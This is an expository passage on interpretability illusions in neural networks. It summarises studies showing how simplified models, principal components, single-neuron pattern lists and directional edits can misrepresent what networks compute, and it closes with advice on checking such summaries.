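*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) reports tests in which simplified models were run in place of the originals. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back in the string.

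The network has two layers with one attention head each. An attention head determines how much information each position receives from the earlier ones. It computes a query vector $q_i$ for the receiving position and a key vector $k_j$ for each possible source, and the weight on source $j$ grows with $q_i^\top k_j$. The first layer roughly computes the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer uses the depth to find the matching bracket.

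Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of the second layer. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training sentences and applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. If the columns of $V$ are the leading directions, the simplified model replaces

$$q_i^\top k_j\quad\text{with}\quad (V^\top q_i)^\top(V^\top k_j)$$

and leaves the rest of the network alone. In a second version, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster.

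For test sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified model needed only four of the 32 dimensions to make the same prediction as the original network nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original network still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Clustering produced a similar gap.

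However, the sentences with familiar patterns were unusually easy. Long patterns rarely repeat, so this set contained no sentence longer than 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences at random from the training distribution, almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new patterns. So the summary failed even on ordinary sentences like those the network was trained on, and in this case a fresh random sample would have been enough to reveal the problem.

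The simplified models preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but blurred its exact value. One of the leading directions encodes this parity, which helps because the bracket to match is always at the current depth. In shallow sentences, parity is enough. After `([]`, the depth is 1, and only the round bracket opened at an odd depth. After `([{}]`, the depth is again 1, but the round bracket opened at depth 1 and the curly one at depth 3, so parity can't determine which to match. On new patterns of up to 32 tokens, the simplified models tended to attend to a position whose depth differed from that of the original model's choice by an even number.

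In a test with deeper nesting than in training, the original network predicted about 75% of the closing brackets correctly. It still did well at depths 11 and 12, where an eight-dimensional version did poorly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that for deep brackets, the network uses additional directions that a decomposition fitted to shallower brackets discards.

A third simplification, which did not depend on any data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original network on every test except the one with deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original network handles deep nesting.

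Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages than in Java. The gap was small for spaces and keywords but larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seems to help copy such names by finding an earlier occurrence and retrieving what came next. When the researchers kept only 16 of this head's 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages.

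Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code usually indicates which bracket comes next. An artificial task where the network had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations also produced no gap. Earlier work found that networks that succeed at this task represent "jump" much like the other verbs. A summary fitted to familiar inputs should also work on new inputs if the network handles both with the same features. If it doesn't, the network may be using new features, or features that were already present but too weak for the summary to include.

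### Why hard attributes take up less variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two attributes of lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy attribute was the value of a single number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each had its own output, so neither was more important to the task. Yet the easy attribute accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

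To measure this, they predicted the activation vector $\phi(x)$ from the attribute's value $f(x)$ by linear regression. With the average activation subtracted, the attribute's share of the variance is

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

The variance an attribute contributes doesn't measure how much it matters to the output. An attribute with two equally common values contributes $s^2/4$ to the total variance if changing it shifts the vector by a distance $s$. Shifts of length 6 and 2 contribute 9 and 1. The first attribute accounts for 90% of their combined variance, but the next layer can give both the same influence by using weights three times as large for the second.

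When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy attribute but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard attribute stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy attributes moved the hard one into even later components.

The discarded part was essential to the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues edited the activations along the average shift for each attribute. Edits along the easy shift could reverse the easy answer for every test input without changing any hard answer. Edits along the hard shift could likewise reverse every hard answer, and they affected the easy answers only when they were extremely large. Each attribute therefore had a direction that controlled its answer across all the tested values of the other attribute, but a plot of the first two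 components would have shown only the easy attribute's direction.

The order of learning explains some of the bias, since training the network on the hard attribute first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also represent a hard attribute in more ways, for example through intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance due to any pattern in the four relevant numbers, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard attribute first.

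Rare attributes also accounted for less variance than common ones, partly for arithmetic reasons. An attribute present in 10% of inputs contributes only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them, even if both shift the vector equally far.

The bias can also favour harder attributes. Image networks with connections that skip layers devoted more variance to shape than to colour for pictures of single objects, although they learned colour faster. Some combinations of training methods also slightly favoured hard attributes. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that small components always contain the hard attributes.

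In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the weekdays looked scrambled in the first two principal components, which missed the order that the model's predictions came to follow. Similarly, 11 components held 95% of the variation in the network with five hidden processes, but a weakly represented dependence between two processes could lie in the other 5%.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs have a similar bias, because their training penalises squared reconstruction error and so favours attributes with high variance. They did not test this. If they are right, a rare or difficult attribute could be missing from a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well.

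### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The choice of data can also affect what a single neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using one vector per sentence with 768 entries, or neurons. For a given neuron, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values and looked for a common pattern. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it was most active for sentences that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

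Two annotators judged lists of this kind without knowing which ones contained random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Patterns also appeared in 82% of the lists for random directions in the activation space, so a clear pattern is little evidence that the network uses a direction to represent anything.

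This happens because the four collections occupy largely separate regions of the activation space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any given direction are often close together, so they share a topic, and that topic differs from region to region.

Some patterns did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common along a neuron's direction. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. About 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice the share expected if trends in the two collections were unrelated. So some directions in BERT have a common meaning across collections, but many that look meaningful in one collection don't have that meaning in another.

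This differs from the mislabelled drinks feature in Llama, which may have had one constant meaning that its label described badly. A better label would not solve the problem for a random direction, because its apparent meaning depends on which sentences are in the collection.

### Edits through an unused path

Editing seems safer than looking for patterns, because it tests what a direction does. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that an edit can produce the right answer through a path that the network does not normally use. Their criticism concerns methods such as distributed alignment search. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, such a method copies the value along $v$ from one input's activation vector, $h_A$, to another's, $h_B$:

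$$h_{\text{new}}=h_B+\big(v^\top h_A-v^\top h_B\big)\,v$$

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The first entry varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it, so it is *disconnected*. The second entry could change the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third entry carries the number to the output.

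Suppose B is the input 1 and A is the input 5, so a successful edit should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction replaced | Edited vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit gives exactly the right output without changing the third entry. The first entry supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the diagonal direction transfers half of it to the second entry, which is doubled in the output. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to represent the number.

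Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for name order in the running sum that connects the layers, and supported that one with further experiments on the mechanism. They think the same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact through a layer that does not seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues observed.

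In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by removing the part that the next step ignores and checking whether the rest still had the effect. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third entry of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. They split it as

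$$(0,\,0,\,1)=(0,\,-0.4,\,0.8)+(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$$

The first part does not affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. An edit using only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

The same calculation for the diagonal direction gives an output of 2.6, which is 40% of the intended effect. The wrong direction therefore scores better on the test in this network. Wu and colleagues note that the original code also rescaled the remaining part to length 1, and they expected this to make the problem worse. In this example, rescaling gives an output of 5 for both directions, so the test rejects neither.

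The definition has the same difficulty as the test. The third entry can also be split as

$$(0,\,0,\,1)=\left(\tfrac13,\,-\tfrac13,\,\tfrac23\right)+\left(-\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13\right)$$

These parts are perpendicular. The output does not depend on the first, and the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ has no component along the second. So even the correct direction is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues are right that such combinations are a normal consequence of the geometry and don't by themselves discredit an edit.

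Replacing whole components gives more information. Suppose the first two entries of the copying network belong to one component and the third to another. Replacing the first component leaves the output at 1, although an edit along one direction inside it raised the output to 5. Replacing the second component also gives 5. In a transformer, the architecture determines which numbers belong to a layer or an attention head, so this comparison is less arbitrary than splitting a vector. If editing along a direction changes the answer but replacing the whole layer does not, we need further evidence that the direction carries a real signal. The layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their results suggest.

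Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Edits in the disputed kind of layer produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much an edit reduced the difference between the two names' scores, which can change substantially without changing the answer. Their experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that editing a layer of little importance can influence the scores, but not that it can reliably control the answer.

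### Motion and colour in the same neurons

A summary can also miss a separation that the network has. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons on a task from neuroscience. Each network received noisy evidence about a direction of motion and a colour, and a signal that determined which of the two to report. The networks were right about 87% of the time. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour and the signal, so a neuron-by-neuron description would suggest that the network doesn't keep motion and colour apart.

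Saha and colleagues looked for two groups of coordinates, one needed only for decisions about motion and the other only for decisions about colour. They tried individual neurons, then rotations of the activation space, then invertible linear changes of coordinates, in which the new axes need not be at right angles. Neurons and rotations failed for every group size from 2 to 50. With an invertible linear change and 15 coordinates per group, setting the motion group to zero reduced accuracy on motion by about 39%, roughly to the level of guessing, and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Setting the colour group to zero greatly reduced accuracy on colour but had little effect on motion.

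Restricting an analysis to directions at right angles can distort the value of an attribute. Suppose that motion adds multiples of (1, 0) to the vector and colour adds multiples of (1, 1). With motion at 3 and colour at 2, the vector is (5, 2). Subtracting the colour part, (2, 2), leaves (3, 0), so motion is still 3. Setting the second entry to zero instead leaves (5, 0), which represents motion at 5.

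A linear transformation is flexible enough that it might create a separation the network doesn't have. To check this, Saha and colleagues scored each split as the smaller of its two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of its two unintended ones. The learned splits averaged 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random transformations that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.01 for transformations trained on shuffled answers. In networks trained on eleven tasks, the method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that shared much of their computation, which is the correct result.

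Single directions were misleading here too. A regression found one direction that explained 77% of the variation in motion and another that explained 76% of the variation in colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The network evidently had enough information elsewhere to perform the task without the removed direction.

The experiment separates two kinds of decision, which is not quite the same as separating two attributes. Saha and colleagues measured accuracy on motion in trials where the network had to report motion, and accuracy on colour in trials where it had to report colour. The motion group could therefore represent the network's decision in those trials instead of the motion itself. One could check this by reading motion from the same coordinates when the network has to report colour. If the same weights still worked, motion would have a common representation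 in both contexts.

Saha and colleagues also tested pretrained models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. In the language models, a linear change of coordinates separated grammar from meaning much better than any grouping of neurons did. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style coordinates shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content coordinates did. With groups of neurons instead, the ratio was only 1.1. These tests measured which inputs lay close together, so they are evidence that the information is separable, but not that the models compute it separately.

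### Checking a summary

The most direct check, which Friedman and colleagues used, is to run the network with the summary in place of the full vectors and count how often its predictions match the original's. Accuracy alone is not enough, since the version with all its attention on one position differed from the original on deep brackets by being more accurate. Matches should be counted separately for each kind of input, because an average over mostly short sentences can hide failures on long ones.

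If the summary agrees less with the network on some inputs, the researcher can add examples of those inputs to the data and refit the summary with the same number of dimensions. If agreement recovers, the original data probably lacked a direction that the network uses on the new inputs. If it stays low, the necessary directions may have too little variance to be kept. The researcher can then add components, or choose them by their effect on the predictions instead of by variance.

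Running the network on what the summary discards is also useful. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the leading principal components, the hard attribute survived better than the easy one. A summary can therefore be sufficient for one attribute while the discarded part is sufficient for another.

Researchers who find a summary by searching should repeat the search on shuffled labels and evaluate random directions in the same way. When they edit a direction, they should also replace the whole layer or attention head that contains it, and test the edit on inputs not used to find it.

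Tests of whether a representation is context-independent should use inputs from a new context. For example, a researcher could find the principal components of a network's activations on pictures of cubes, then run the network with only those components on pictures of balls. If the original network identifies the balls' colours correctly and the simplified one does not, the researcher should then restore the missing components one at a time. The simplified network may fail even though colour has the same direction for both shapes, because the original network uses a discarded component to find the ball.
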